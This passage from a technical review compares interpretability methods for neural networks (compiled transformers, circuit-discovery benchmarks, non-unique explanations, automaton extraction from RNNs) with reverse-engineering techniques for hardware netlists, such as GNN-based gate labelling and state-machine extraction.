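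Like a synthesis tool, Tracr maps operations to a library of parts, but it does little of the optimisation that makes a netlist hard to read. Each variable keeps its own labelled dimensions throughout the network, even in layers that don't use it.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by training a step that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the compressed model dropped unneeded inputs, such as whether a token is "a", and stored the positions in overlapping directions, a form of superposition.

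A program that sorts numbers gave a different result. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean they point in the same direction). The original has a separate dimension for each position a number might move to, whereas the compressed model seems to store the position as the size of a single value. The RASP program therefore no longer described the compressed model exactly, which is the same problem that optimisation across module boundaries causes in hardware.

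### Training a network around a known algorithm

In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues keep the compiled model as a reference and train a new transformer to match its internals. They assign each working part of the compiled model to a component of the new transformer and leave some attention heads unassigned.

The training relies on activation patching. Suppose the new network's first MLP layer should compute `is_x`, the main input is x, a, c, x, and a second input is c, x, x, a. On the second input, `is_x` is 0, 1, 1, 0. Substituting these values for the originals in the compiled model changes its output on the main input to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Training pushes the new network to give the same output when its first MLP layer's activations on the main input are replaced with those from the second input.

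An earlier version of this method patched only the assigned components, so the others could do part of the computation undetected. Gupta and colleagues added a rule that patching an unassigned component must leave the output unchanged, and called the result strict interchange intervention training. They trained their 16 main models until both rules held on every validation example. In the finished networks, patching an unassigned component changed at most 9% of a model's outputs, and almost none in most models.

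Harsher tests gave worse results, especially for the fraction program, one of the 16. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all its unassigned components with their average activations at once, essentially none of its answers stayed within 0.05 of the original. About 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. The 14 models that classify tokens did better, with accuracies between 63% and 100%.

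Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing so many activations can push any network into an abnormal state. But their training had also patched the unassigned components only one at a time, so several of them together could still affect the output. When they later added 69 models, they patched a random set of these components at once to make backup components less likely. The full collection has 86 models, all of which implement RASP programs except one that performs a language task.

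### How well methods find the known neural circuit

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five methods of finding neural circuits. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, patching each connection and removing those with little effect. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off parts of the network, with a penalty for each part left on. One version masks components and another masks connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, to estimate the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps.

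Each method scores connections, and the researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well these scores separate the true neural circuit from the rest. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

ACDC did best overall. The table shows how often an AUROC drawn at random from its 16 results would be higher than one drawn from another method's results, with ties counted as half:

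| Other method | ACDC higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

ACDC's advantage over the last two methods is small, and the difference from EAP-IG isn't statistically significant. On a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beat ACDC.

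Earlier comparisons had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, but they relied mostly on neural circuits people had found by hand. The best-known one explains how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues patched that model's components and found that some outside the published neural circuit mattered more than some inside it. Patching the first MLP layer changed the result 99.9% of the time. The published neural circuit leaves that layer out because the original researchers didn't study it, so a method could score lower for correctly including it.

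The ranking may also partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained their models. They found very small gradients in these networks, possibly because training had continued until the networks followed both rules perfectly. The small gradients could explain why EAP, which depends on gradients, did so badly.

### Known and unknown neural circuits in one benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, combines one network whose algorithm is known with four ordinary language models. Its tasks are the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

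Nobody knows the true neural circuits in the ordinary models, so MIB measures how well a proposed neural circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the whole network N. Everything outside C gets its activations from a changed input with a different answer. The measure is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the other one, and ∅ means that every component has been replaced. If the full network prefers "Mary" by 4 points, the fully replaced one prefers "John" by 4, and the neural circuit prefers "Mary" by 2, then faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

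A large neural circuit can easily be faithful, so MIB repeats the measurement at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The circuit-model distance is the area between the resulting curve and 1, so 0 is the best score. These are some of the results for the Mary and John task:

| Method | AUROC, known neural circuit | Distance, GPT-2 Small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 | Distance, Llama-3.1 |
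|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Patching every connection computes exactly what edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates, yet it did worse than random scores on the known neural circuit. One possible reason is that the researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow. It also tests each connection separately, so it can miss effects that appear only when several connections change together.

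Information flow routes, in the last row, looks for components whose output resembles another component's input, without patching anything. It ties with the inputs version of EAP-IG on the known neural circuit, but it does far worse on the ordinary models and scores worse than random on Llama-3.1. A good result on the network with ground truth is therefore weak evidence of how this method will do on a real language model.

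MIB's second track tests whether researchers can find a particular variable, such as the carry in an addition. For example, 17 + 25 produces a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't. If a method has found the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1, the best method got the predicted answer in 65% of such tests at its best layer. Selecting individual neurons reached 58%, and selecting features from a sparse autoencoder reached 55%. On the science questions, the best method reached 84% for a variable that records the position of the correct answer.

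The methods may have scored lower on the carry because Llama has no clean carry variable. Lindsey and colleagues found no carry in the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36 + 59. Without ground truth, a bad search method and a wrong guess about the algorithm can produce the same low score.

Researchers have since submitted new methods to MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods, or filtering out components with unstable effects, helped find neural circuits. Methods that could learn nonlinear features were substantially better at finding variables.

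### How realistic are these networks?

In compiled transformers, unlike trained ones, most weights and activations are 0 and each feature has its own dimension. An interpretability tool could rely on these properties and then fail on a trained network, just as a netlist tool that works on small arithmetic designs may fail on a complete chip.

InterpBench's training removes some of the difference between compiled and ordinarily trained networks. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of a compiled model and an InterpBench model with that of an ordinarily trained one. On their measure, where 0 means identical, the compiled model scored 6.87 and the InterpBench model scored 0.16. They also ran ACDC on several models of each kind and measured how accuracy changed as it removed more components. The correlation between these changes and those in ordinary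 models was 0.57 for compiled models and 0.80 for InterpBench models. But similar weight distributions don't guarantee similar algorithms, and the researchers chose the algorithm for both the compiled and the InterpBench models.

Some evidence suggests that RASP programs resemble what transformers learn. *Thinking Like Transformers* reports that the programs help predict how many layers and heads a trained transformer needs for a task. The attention patterns match less consistently. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), a transformer trained to reverse a sequence only partly matched the RASP program's pattern.

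InterpBench's models also perform only one task each. They have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues didn't use them to test sparse autoencoders. The benchmark therefore mostly lacks superposition, which is the largest obstacle to interpreting language models.

Hardware researchers can make realistic tests more easily by running open-source designs through an ordinary synthesis tool. Language models come from training on huge amounts of text, a process no compiler imitates. Compiled models are still useful when researchers need many examples with known answers. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), for instance, uses them to train another network to translate weights into programs.

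Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, not as full validation. Gupta and colleagues go further, arguing that methods that fail on InterpBench won't give faithful results on the largest language models. Their finding about gradients weakens this argument, since EAP may have failed because of an oddity of InterpBench. In MIB's tests, EAP came close to the best methods on several ordinary models.

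### Many explanations for one small network

InterpBench scores every answer against a single neural circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network has only one valid explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and looked for explanations made of logic gates. An explanation had to state which gates produce the output and which neurons hold the gates' values.

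Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and it computes XOR. They searched it in two ways. In one search, they tried every subgraph, kept those that still computed XOR perfectly, and listed the gates that could describe each neuron. In the other, they started from two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the formulas' gates under patching. Each search revealed two kinds of non-uniqueness:

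| What wasn't unique | Test that the candidates passed | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| The neural circuit | Computes XOR perfectly by itself | 85 |
| The gates assigned to a neural circuit | Agree with the neurons' activations | About 536 per neural circuit |
| The algorithm | Predicts the result of every patch | Both formulas tested |
| The location of the algorithm | Predicts the result of every patch | 159 across both formulas |

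That makes 45,702 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons, most of them incompatible with each other.

#### One neuron as two different gates

A second XOR network of the same size shows how one neural circuit can have several readings. In one of its neural circuits, each of the two neurons in the first hidden layer has three levels of activation. To read such a neuron as a gate, a researcher has to choose a cutoff and count everything above it as 1:

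| Inputs | Activation | Low cutoff | High cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| One is 1 | Medium | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

The low cutoff makes the neuron a NAND gate, and the high cutoff makes it a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so the network needs one of each. One valid reading labels the first neuron the NAND and the second the NOR, and another reverses them. Méloux and colleagues list 24 valid readings of this neural circuit, which differ in how they label these neurons and the later ones.

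A netlist doesn't have this ambiguity, because its wires carry only 0 or 1.

Some of the explanations differ less than the counts suggest. In the same network, the search that started from formulas accepted both "NAND and OR" and "not (AND or NOR)", which are two ways of writing the same function. They occupy the same neurons, with some of the 0s and 1s swapped. A hardware tool that compares functions would treat them as equal. Other differences are real, such as whether the OR is in the first or the third neuron of its layer.

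#### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on many networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons each, and n outputs. As k grew from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from neural circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. The first method's true counts are higher because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

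Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the extra tasks left less spare capacity for alternative circuits. The decline stopped being significant after four gates. Language models perform many tasks, so there is some reason to hope that they are less ambiguous for their size.

The researchers also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid neural circuits in its last layers. This is weak evidence about large networks because the part they searched had only three neurons in most layers, and the layers with 128 neurons were too big to search.

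#### Choosing between explanations, or keeping several

One response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since it didn't leave only one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation that describes a completely different algorithm.

A stricter test would require an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out. InterpBench's strict training applies a similar rule when it builds a network, by requiring that unassigned components have no effect. In the XOR example, the stricter test would reject both the NAND and NOR labels, because each ignores one of the neuron's three levels. The label "counts how many inputs are 1" describes all three levels and doesn't depend on a cutoff. Méloux and colleagues also suggest combining several kinds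 of evidence, as Vilas and colleagues recommend, so that an explanation doesn't depend on passing a single test.

It may also be reasonable to accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. If the goal is to predict or control a network, any explanation that reliably makes this possible may be good enough. The choice matters more when editing the network. If two explanations place the same OR gate in different neurons, following one means changing different weights than following the other, and the edits may have different side effects.

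## Training graph neural networks to label gates

Researchers can use a design to train a tool, as well as to test one, if they know which module each gate belongs to. *GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) did this with a graph neural network, which computes a list of numbers for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. The network takes a flattened netlist and labels every gate as part of an adder, a multiplier, a comparator or another kind of module. A bitslice search finds only the functions in its library, and Alrahis and colleagues hoped that a trained network would also recognise variants that are not in any library.

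### Following one gate through the network

GNN-RE represents each gate as a node and each wire between gates as an edge. It ignores the direction of the wires so that information can pass both ways. Each gate's starting features record its connections to the chip's inputs and outputs, its number of inputs and outputs, and the number of gates of each type within two wires of it.

The full adder from the first section makes a convenient example, with its carry written as ab + c(a XOR b). One column then has five gates:

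```
x = XOR(a, b)
s = XOR(x, c)
p = AND(a, b)
q = AND(x, c)
d = OR(p, q)
```

Here s is the sum, c the incoming carry and d the outgoing carry. In the middle of a wide adder, gate q has three neighbours: gate x, gate d, and the OR gate in the next lower column, which produces c. Their counts of nearby gates, including themselves, are:

| Gate | AND | XOR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 5 | 3 | 2 |
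| x | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OR gate that produces c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of q's three neighbours | 7/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 |

The network then updates every gate's list of numbers by message passing. In the simplest version that Alrahis and colleagues tried, the new list for a gate v is

new h(v) = max(0, [W × average of h(u) over v's neighbours u, B × h(v)])

The square brackets place the two results side by side, and the maximum replaces negative numbers with 0. W and B are tables of weights that training adjusts. In this small example, each has one row. The row in W adds the XOR and OR counts and subtracts the AND count, so q's neighbours give 8/3 + 8/3 − 7/3 = 3. The row in B subtracts the XOR count from the AND count, so q's own list gives 5 − 3 = 2. The new list for q is (3, 2).

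All the other gates update at the same time. The new list for q depends on gates up to three wires away, because its neighbours' counts include gates up to two wires from each neighbour. Each further update extends this distance by one wire. After the last update, a final layer turns a gate's list into a probability for each kind of module, and the gate gets the most probable label.

The real network starts with 33 features per gate and computes hundreds of numbers in each update. Alrahis and colleagues settled on a version that uses attention to weight each neighbour, instead of taking a plain average.

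Message passing makes labelling much more accurate. On the largest set of designs, GNN-RE labelled 98.9% of gates correctly, compared with 81% for a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that used only each gate's starting features. But using information from more distant gates doesn't always help. When Alrahis and colleagues let each update draw on gates four wires away instead of two, the network got worse at recognising control logic, because the control blocks were small and their gates picked up too much information from nearby adders and multipliers.

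### What the 98.82% average covers

Alrahis and colleagues report that GNN-RE labels 98.82% of gates correctly, a mean over nine sets of designs. Eight of the sets contain small designs that they made themselves. In some of these designs, two adders feed a multiplier. In others, a comparator determines whether the design adds or multiplies its inputs. The largest set combines all 37 of these designs and has 104,727 gates, so each design counts at least twice in the average.

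The test designs in these eight sets follow the same plans as the training designs and differ mainly in word width. The high accuracy shows that GNN-RE can find the boundaries between modules in designs similar to those it was trained on, but it is weak evidence of how well GNN-RE would work on a complete chip.

Only the ninth set in the average includes public benchmarks. These benchmarks are a 128-bit adder and a 64-bit multiplier from the EPFL collection, a 4-bit adder and a 4-bit comparator from the 74X series, and c6288, a 16-bit multiplier from the ISCAS-85 collection. Each of these netlists contains a single module, so GNN-RE did not have to find boundaries between modules.

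The 98.82% doesn't include any post-processing. For single modules, Alrahis and colleagues also used a majority vote, which gives the whole netlist the label that most of its gates received. GNN-RE labelled 89% of the gates in c6288 as multiplier and 11% as adder, so the vote correctly labelled c6288 as a multiplier. The vote was also correct for every other single module they tested. An analyst can use it only after finding where a module begins and ends.

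The mistakes in c6288 are understandable, since a multiplier has to add up partial products. Labelling multiplier gates as adder gates accounted for 40% of GNN-RE's errors. An analyst might want to know about both the multiplier and the adders inside it, but GNN-RE gives each gate only one label.

### Less familiar designs

Two later papers tested GNN-RE on designs that differ more from its training data. *AppGNN* (Bücher, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) tested it on approximate adders, which save space and power by sometimes giving a slightly wrong sum. For example, an engineer can copy the lowest bits of one input straight to the output. Other adders in the tests came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best ones.

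In *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained GNN-RE with a different gate library. They tested it on adders and multipliers with unfamiliar structures, and on a system-on-chip where the labels were large blocks such as the processor core and the memory interface.

| Test | Source | Gates labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Largest set of GNN-RE's own designs | Alrahis and colleagues | 98.9% |
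| The same designs with another gate library | Cai and colleagues | 97.1% |
| Adders and multipliers with other structures | Cai and colleagues | 92.8% |
| A carry-skip adder, after training on three other kinds of adder | Alrahis and colleagues | 87.3% |
| A system-on-chip, after training on variants of another one | Cai and colleagues | 63.3% |
| Approximate adders from a genetic algorithm | Bücher and colleagues | 53.8% |

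The adders in the last row are the most like a trained neural network, because no engineer chose their structure. Accuracy on them recovered to 89.6% when Bücher and colleagues trained on 28 additional approximate adders, simple ones that set their lowest output bits to 0. Their own tool, AppGNN, reached 81% without training on any real approximate adders. Its training data instead included ordinary adders from which they had deleted some gates and the logic feeding them. But AppGNN did 14 percentage points worse than GNN-RE on multipliers from the genetic algorithm, so the deletions didn't help with every kind of approximate design.

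Even so, a learned classifier can recognize an approximate adder, which an equivalence check against an exact adder would reject because their outputs differ on some inputs.

Module types missing from the training data are a harder problem. GNN-RE's final layer can only assign types it was trained on, so it would label the gates of an unfamiliar encryption unit as adder, comparator or another known type. Alrahis and colleagues assume that the analyst has a description of the chip and can use it to choose suitable training designs, but such a description wouldn't mention a hardware Trojan.

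The network also has to be retrained for a different gate library, because its starting features are counts of the gate types in one library. The netlists in all three papers came from the same synthesis tool, so it is unclear how well a trained network would work on netlists from another tool.

Karadağ and colleagues criticize GNN-RE, among other methods, for being tested on netlists without logic merged across modules. They also could not reproduce the key results of GNN-RE or AppGNN from the published material. The 97.1% that Cai and colleagues obtained is some independent support for GNN-RE's accuracy on its own designs.

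Other learned tools use more information or have narrower goals. FGNN uses the Boolean functions of gates as well as their connections, according to *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022). *ReVEAL* (2025) infers a multiplier's architecture to help a formal tool verify the multiplier, while *RELIC-GNN* (2025) identifies the flip-flops that hold a chip's control state. *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging* (2026) describes an attempt to defeat such tools by hiding a chip's structure so that GNN-RE and FGNN give misleading labels.

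### Where the labels come from

Researchers can get labelled gates with little effort. Cai and colleagues set the synthesis tool to preserve module boundaries while it generates the gates, and record which module each gate came from. They then flatten the netlist and keep the labels. Researchers can turn the same source code into many labelled netlists by changing the synthesis settings.

A gate that served two modules would have no single correct label. Preserving module boundaries avoids this problem by preventing synthesis from creating such gates. The usual way of making training data therefore produces the simplified netlists that Karadağ and colleagues criticise.

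The supply of realistic source code is also limited, because companies protect their designs. Synthesizing the same code with different settings can vary the gates, but it mostly keeps the designer's architecture. Cai and colleagues tried to get more variety by having language models write new versions of the modules in PicoSoC, an open-source system-on-chip, from descriptions of what each module should do.

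Language models often make mistakes in such code, but Cai and colleagues noticed that incorrect code can still produce a netlist with roughly the right structure. For example, an address calculation with a local mistake may use nearly the same connections as the correct version. Mistakes in control logic tend to do more damage because they spread through the design's states and outputs.

They therefore didn't check whether each version worked. They used a pretrained network to compare its netlist with the original's, and discarded versions whose similarity score was too low. After training GNN-RE on the remaining versions, they tested it on NEORV32, a different open-source system-on-chip:

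| Training data from PicoSoC | Gates labelled correctly | Average F1 over kinds of module |
|---|---|---|
| Variants made by fixed rules | 63.3% | 43.6% |
| Language-model versions chosen at random | 56.9% | 46.4% |
| Language-model versions with similarity of at least 0.70 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model versions with similarity of at least 0.95 | 84.5% | 55.0% |

The F1 score for a kind of module is high only if GNN-RE finds most of its gates and rarely gives that label to other gates. The average counts every kind equally, however few gates it has. The 55% in the last row means GNN-RE did poorly on some kinds of module, even though it labelled most gates correctly.

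The table also shows how much the similarity threshold matters. Cai and colleagues could compare thresholds only because they had the correct labels for NEORV32.

Pretraining on large numbers of circuits hasn't removed the need for labels so far. Cai and colleagues trained only a small classifier on the output of DeepGate4, a network pretrained this way. The classifier correctly labelled 46% of the gates in GNN-RE's test designs, or 48% with filtered language-model data. They caution that GNN-RE had an advantage because all of its weights could adapt to the task.

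### Reading a program from a network's weights

The closest neural equivalent is a model that reads another network's weights and describes what they compute. Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformers, can supply training data for such a model, much as synthesis does for GNN-RE. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* reports training a model on a large set of compiled weights and their programs. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals.

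These results are for compiled weights. Ordinary training produces much messier ones, and the difference is probably greater than that between two systems-on-chip.

Nobody can produce labelled examples of ordinary networks in the same way. Researchers could train thousands of small networks on modular addition, but they would know only the task, not the algorithm each network had learned. The dispute over whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms shows how hard it can be to label even one well-studied network. GNN-RE avoids this problem because its labels are just module names, such as "adder", which are in the source code.

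GNN-RE's method would also need changes before it could label neurons. The neurons in a layer usually all have the same type, so counting the types of nearby neurons would provide little information. Fully connected layers cause the same problem as they do for DANA, because with an unweighted average, every neuron in a layer would receive the same message. The update would have to use the weights.

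Language models can label features without a set of correct answers. Researchers show a language model some texts that activate a feature and ask what the texts have in common. They can then test whether the proposed label predicts the feature's activations on new texts. A label can do well on this test and still be wrong about a few inputs, for example because of feature absorption.

Another approach derives a program directly from the network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) shows how to translate a small transformer into a RASP-like program with exactly the same behaviour, if the network's normalisation steps can be treated as linear. The method then removes parts of the program while checking that its behaviour still matches the network's, and replaces learned parts with simple operations where possible. The result is often short and readable.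 The method needs no labelled examples, because it checks the program against the original network, but it was tested only on small models trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages.

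## Extracting state machines from netlists and recurrent networks

A chip's control logic, usually a finite-state machine, determines when the chip uses its adders, so an analyst can label every adder and still not know when it is used. Recurrent neural networks pose a similar problem because their response to an input depends on what came before. They process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Researchers in both fields have tried to recover an explicit diagram of the states and the transitions between them.

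### A lock with two flip-flops

Suppose an electronic lock shuts permanently after three wrong passwords in a row. It handles one attempt per clock cycle, and its input x is 1 for a correct password and 0 for a wrong one. Two flip-flops, q1 and q0, hold its state, and the gates compute their next values as

next q1 = q1q0 + (NOT x)(q1 + q0)

next q0 = q1q0 + (NOT x)(NOT q0)

Both flip-flops are 0 after a reset. A wrong password then makes next q1 equal to 0 and next q0 equal to 1, so the lock moves from 00 to 01. Working through the other combinations gives the whole machine:

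| State (q1, q0) | Next state, wrong password | Next state, correct password | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 00 | No recent failures |
| 01 | 10 | 00 | One failure |
| 10 | 11 | 00 | Two failures |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | Locked |

As a state diagram, it looks like this:

```
00 --wrong--> 01 --wrong--> 10 --wrong--> 11
00, 01, 10 --correct--> 00
11 --any password--> 11
```

The diagram shows at once that no transition leads out of state 11, which is hard to see in the equations. The analyst has to supply the meanings in the last column.

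This example was easy because the state flip-flops and the reset state were given. *Hardware Honeypot* (2023) points out that exact methods can extract the state machine once an analyst knows both. The uncertain part is finding the few state flip-flops among thousands that hold data.

### Finding the state flip-flops

A machine's next state depends on its current one, so state flip-flops lie on feedback loops. In the lock, each of the two flip-flops feeds itself and the other. *ReIGNN* (Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo, 2021) describes an early method that counted every flip-flop on such a loop as a state flip-flop. This method included too many, because a register that keeps a running total also feeds itself. Shi and colleagues improved the method by discarding candidates that don't affect a control signal, such as the select wire of a multiplexer or the enable input of a register.

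Other methods look for strongly connected components, which are groups of flip-flops in which each flip-flop can reach every other through the gates. They assume a state machine forms a small component of its own. Karadağ and colleagues warn that feedback between control and data often merges most of a real design into one large component.

#### RELIC and its thresholds

*Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, by Meade, Jin and colleagues, introduced RELIC, a tool that relies on a different property. The bits of a data register usually have similar fan-in cones, while each state flip-flop tends to depend on its own conditions. RELIC therefore looks for flip-flops that resemble few others.

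RELIC first rewrites the netlist using only AND gates, OR gates and inverters. To compare two flip-flops, it starts with the gates that drive them. If the gates have different types, the score is 0. If they have the same type, RELIC compares their inputs in the same way, going back a set number of levels. It then pairs off as many inputs as it can, using only pairs whose score reaches a threshold. The gates' score is the number of pairs divided by the number of inputs.

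In the lock, each flip-flop's input comes from an OR gate with two AND terms. Both flip-flops have the term q1q0, which matches perfectly. Their other terms are (NOT x)(q1 + q0) and (NOT x)(NOT q0). These share NOT x, but one has an OR gate where the other has an inverter, so this pair scores ½. The pair doesn't count at a threshold of 0.7, which gives the two flip-flops a score of ½, but it does count at 0.4, and they then score 1, as if they were two bits of the same data register.

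Meade and colleagues report that RELIC found all the state flip-flops in their test designs but also flagged others wrongly. In an 8051 microcontroller, it narrowed 578 flip-flops down to 63 candidates. In a serial-port design with 59 flip-flops, it flagged about a third, although only a tenth hold control state. Even with a different threshold, it wrongly flagged about 20% of the flip-flops. The researchers think this is because the design consists of two independent modules, whose flip-flops can distort the comparison.

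#### ReIGNN and the problem of rare targets

ReIGNN replaces the thresholds with a trained graph neural network. Its inputs include gate types and two measures of a node's centrality: how often it lies on the shortest path between two other nodes, and how close it is to all the others. State flip-flops should score high on both because control signals reach many parts of a chip. After the network classifies the flip-flops, ReIGNN relabels one from state to data if it isn't on a feedback loop within a strongly connected component.

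Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues tested their tool on ten designs it hadn't seen in training. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of state and data flip-flops labelled correctly. Plain accuracy would be misleading because state flip-flops can be rare. Their AES encryption design has 15 state flip-flops out of 2,994, so a tool that labelled every flip-flop as data would be 99.5% accurate.

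When the designs used one flip-flop per state, ReIGNN averaged 94.7%. RELIC averaged between 68% and 87%, depending on which of three published threshold sets the researchers chose. On four versions of the AES design, ReIGNN missed at most one state flip-flop and wrongly flagged 9 to 11 others. RELIC wrongly flagged 55 to 71 with its best thresholds and missed all 15 state flip-flops with the other two sets.

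ReIGNN's worst result was 74.6%, on another serial-port design, where it labelled the flip-flops of counters as state. Whether this is a mistake depends on the definition of state. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a counter is a finite-state machine, but they classify its flip-flops as data because those flip-flops don't hold the state of the control logic.

*RELIC-GNN* reports much worse results for its predecessors, using reimplementations because the originals weren't available. ReIGNN found 95% of the state flip-flops on average, but only 19% of the flip-flops it flagged were state flip-flops. The two sets of results needn't conflict. If a design has 10 state flip-flops and 990 data flip-flops, a tool that correctly classifies 95% of each kind will flag about 59, of which only about one in six will be state flip-flops.

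RELIC-GNN groups flip-flops by learned descriptions of their fan-in cones. It labels any group with fewer than four members as state, on the assumption that data words have at least four bits. It found every state flip-flop in 19 designs, but on average 30% of the flip-flops it flagged were state flip-flops. In the largest design, which has 113,432 flip-flops, it must have flagged about 1,700 to find 10 state flip-flops.

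#### What a wrong selection does to the lock

Overlooking a state flip-flop can make the diagram wrong. If the analyst misses q0 and treats it as an outside input, the diagram will show that q1 can change from 1 back to 0 whenever q0 is 0 and the password is correct. The diagram then has two states, each of which can lead to itself or the other, and no longer shows the permanent lock.

If the analyst includes extra flip-flops, the state machine still shows the lock's behaviour, but the behaviour is much harder to see. Adding ten data flip-flops that can take any value in any cycle turns the four states into 4,096 and the seven arrows into more than 7 million.

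### Building the transition graph

*Netlist Reverse Engineering for High-Level Functionality Reconstruction* (Meade, Zhang and Jin, 2016) introduced REFSM, a tool that reconstructs control logic from a flattened netlist. The tool starts from the reset state, finds every state that can follow, and repeats the search from each new state.

Extraction is difficult when a circuit has many inputs, since 30 input wires give over a billion combinations per state. REFSM can skip testing many of them, because a 0 on one input of an AND gate makes the gate's other inputs irrelevant, but it still has to account for every combination. *Highway to HAL* describes a similar extraction tool whose running time also grows quickly with the size of the state register and the complexity of the feedback logic.

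Geist, Meade and colleagues (2023), in *Improving FSM State Enumeration Performance for Hardware Security with RECUT and REFSM-SAT*, avoid most of this work by using a SAT solver. They turn the gates into logical conditions, fix the current state, and have the solver find any next state. They then rule out that answer and run the solver again. For the lock in state 01, the search might go like this:

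1. The solver finds that x = 0 leads to 10.
2. With 10 ruled out, it finds that x = 1 leads to 00.
3. With 00 ruled out too, it finds no solution, so 01 has exactly two successors.

This procedure finds one example input for each transition, whereas REFSM can list all the conditions that cause it. An analyst looking for a suspicious extra state may not need the full list.

The two methods produced identical graphs on every design that REFSM could finish. They took about the same time on small designs, but the solver was far faster when many input combinations caused the same transition. On ibex, a 32-bit processor which averages 5.6 million conditions per transition, REFSM took 36 minutes and the solver took 0.31 seconds. On cv32e40s, another 32-bit processor, REFSM hadn't finished after four days.

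Geist and colleagues also speed up the search by first removing gates that can't affect the next state. They keep the whole fan-in cone of each state flip-flop, because keeping only the gates on paths between state flip-flops would remove too much. For example, an inverter outside those paths may ensure that two control wires always have opposite values. Without it, the tool could set both to 1 and report a transition that the chip can't make. They let all non-state flip-flops take any value, so the graph may still include some transitions that never occur in the running chip.

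An analyst can also use the recovered machine to change the chip's behaviour. *Highway to HAL* altered the transition logic of a state machine and generated a modified netlist. In the lock, changing the arrow from 10 to 11 so that it leads back to 00 would allow unlimited password attempts.

### Dividing up a network's hidden states

A recurrent network has the same general form as the lock. It computes its next hidden state from the current one and the next input, and its final part turns the hidden state into an output. For a network that accepts or rejects sequences, the natural machine to extract is a finite automaton, a finite-state machine with each state labeled "accept" or "reject".

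In an ordinary recurrent layer, every hidden unit can affect every other at the next step, so the whole layer is one strongly connected component. The clues used to find state flip-flops in a netlist therefore don't help with recurrent networks. The researcher already knows where the state is, but has to decide which hidden states to treat as the same.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes two earlier solutions. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each hidden unit's range into equal intervals, which cut the space of hidden states into boxes. Starting from the initial state, they fed the network each possible symbol, recorded which box the new hidden state landed in, and continued from there. Each box they reached became a state of the automaton.

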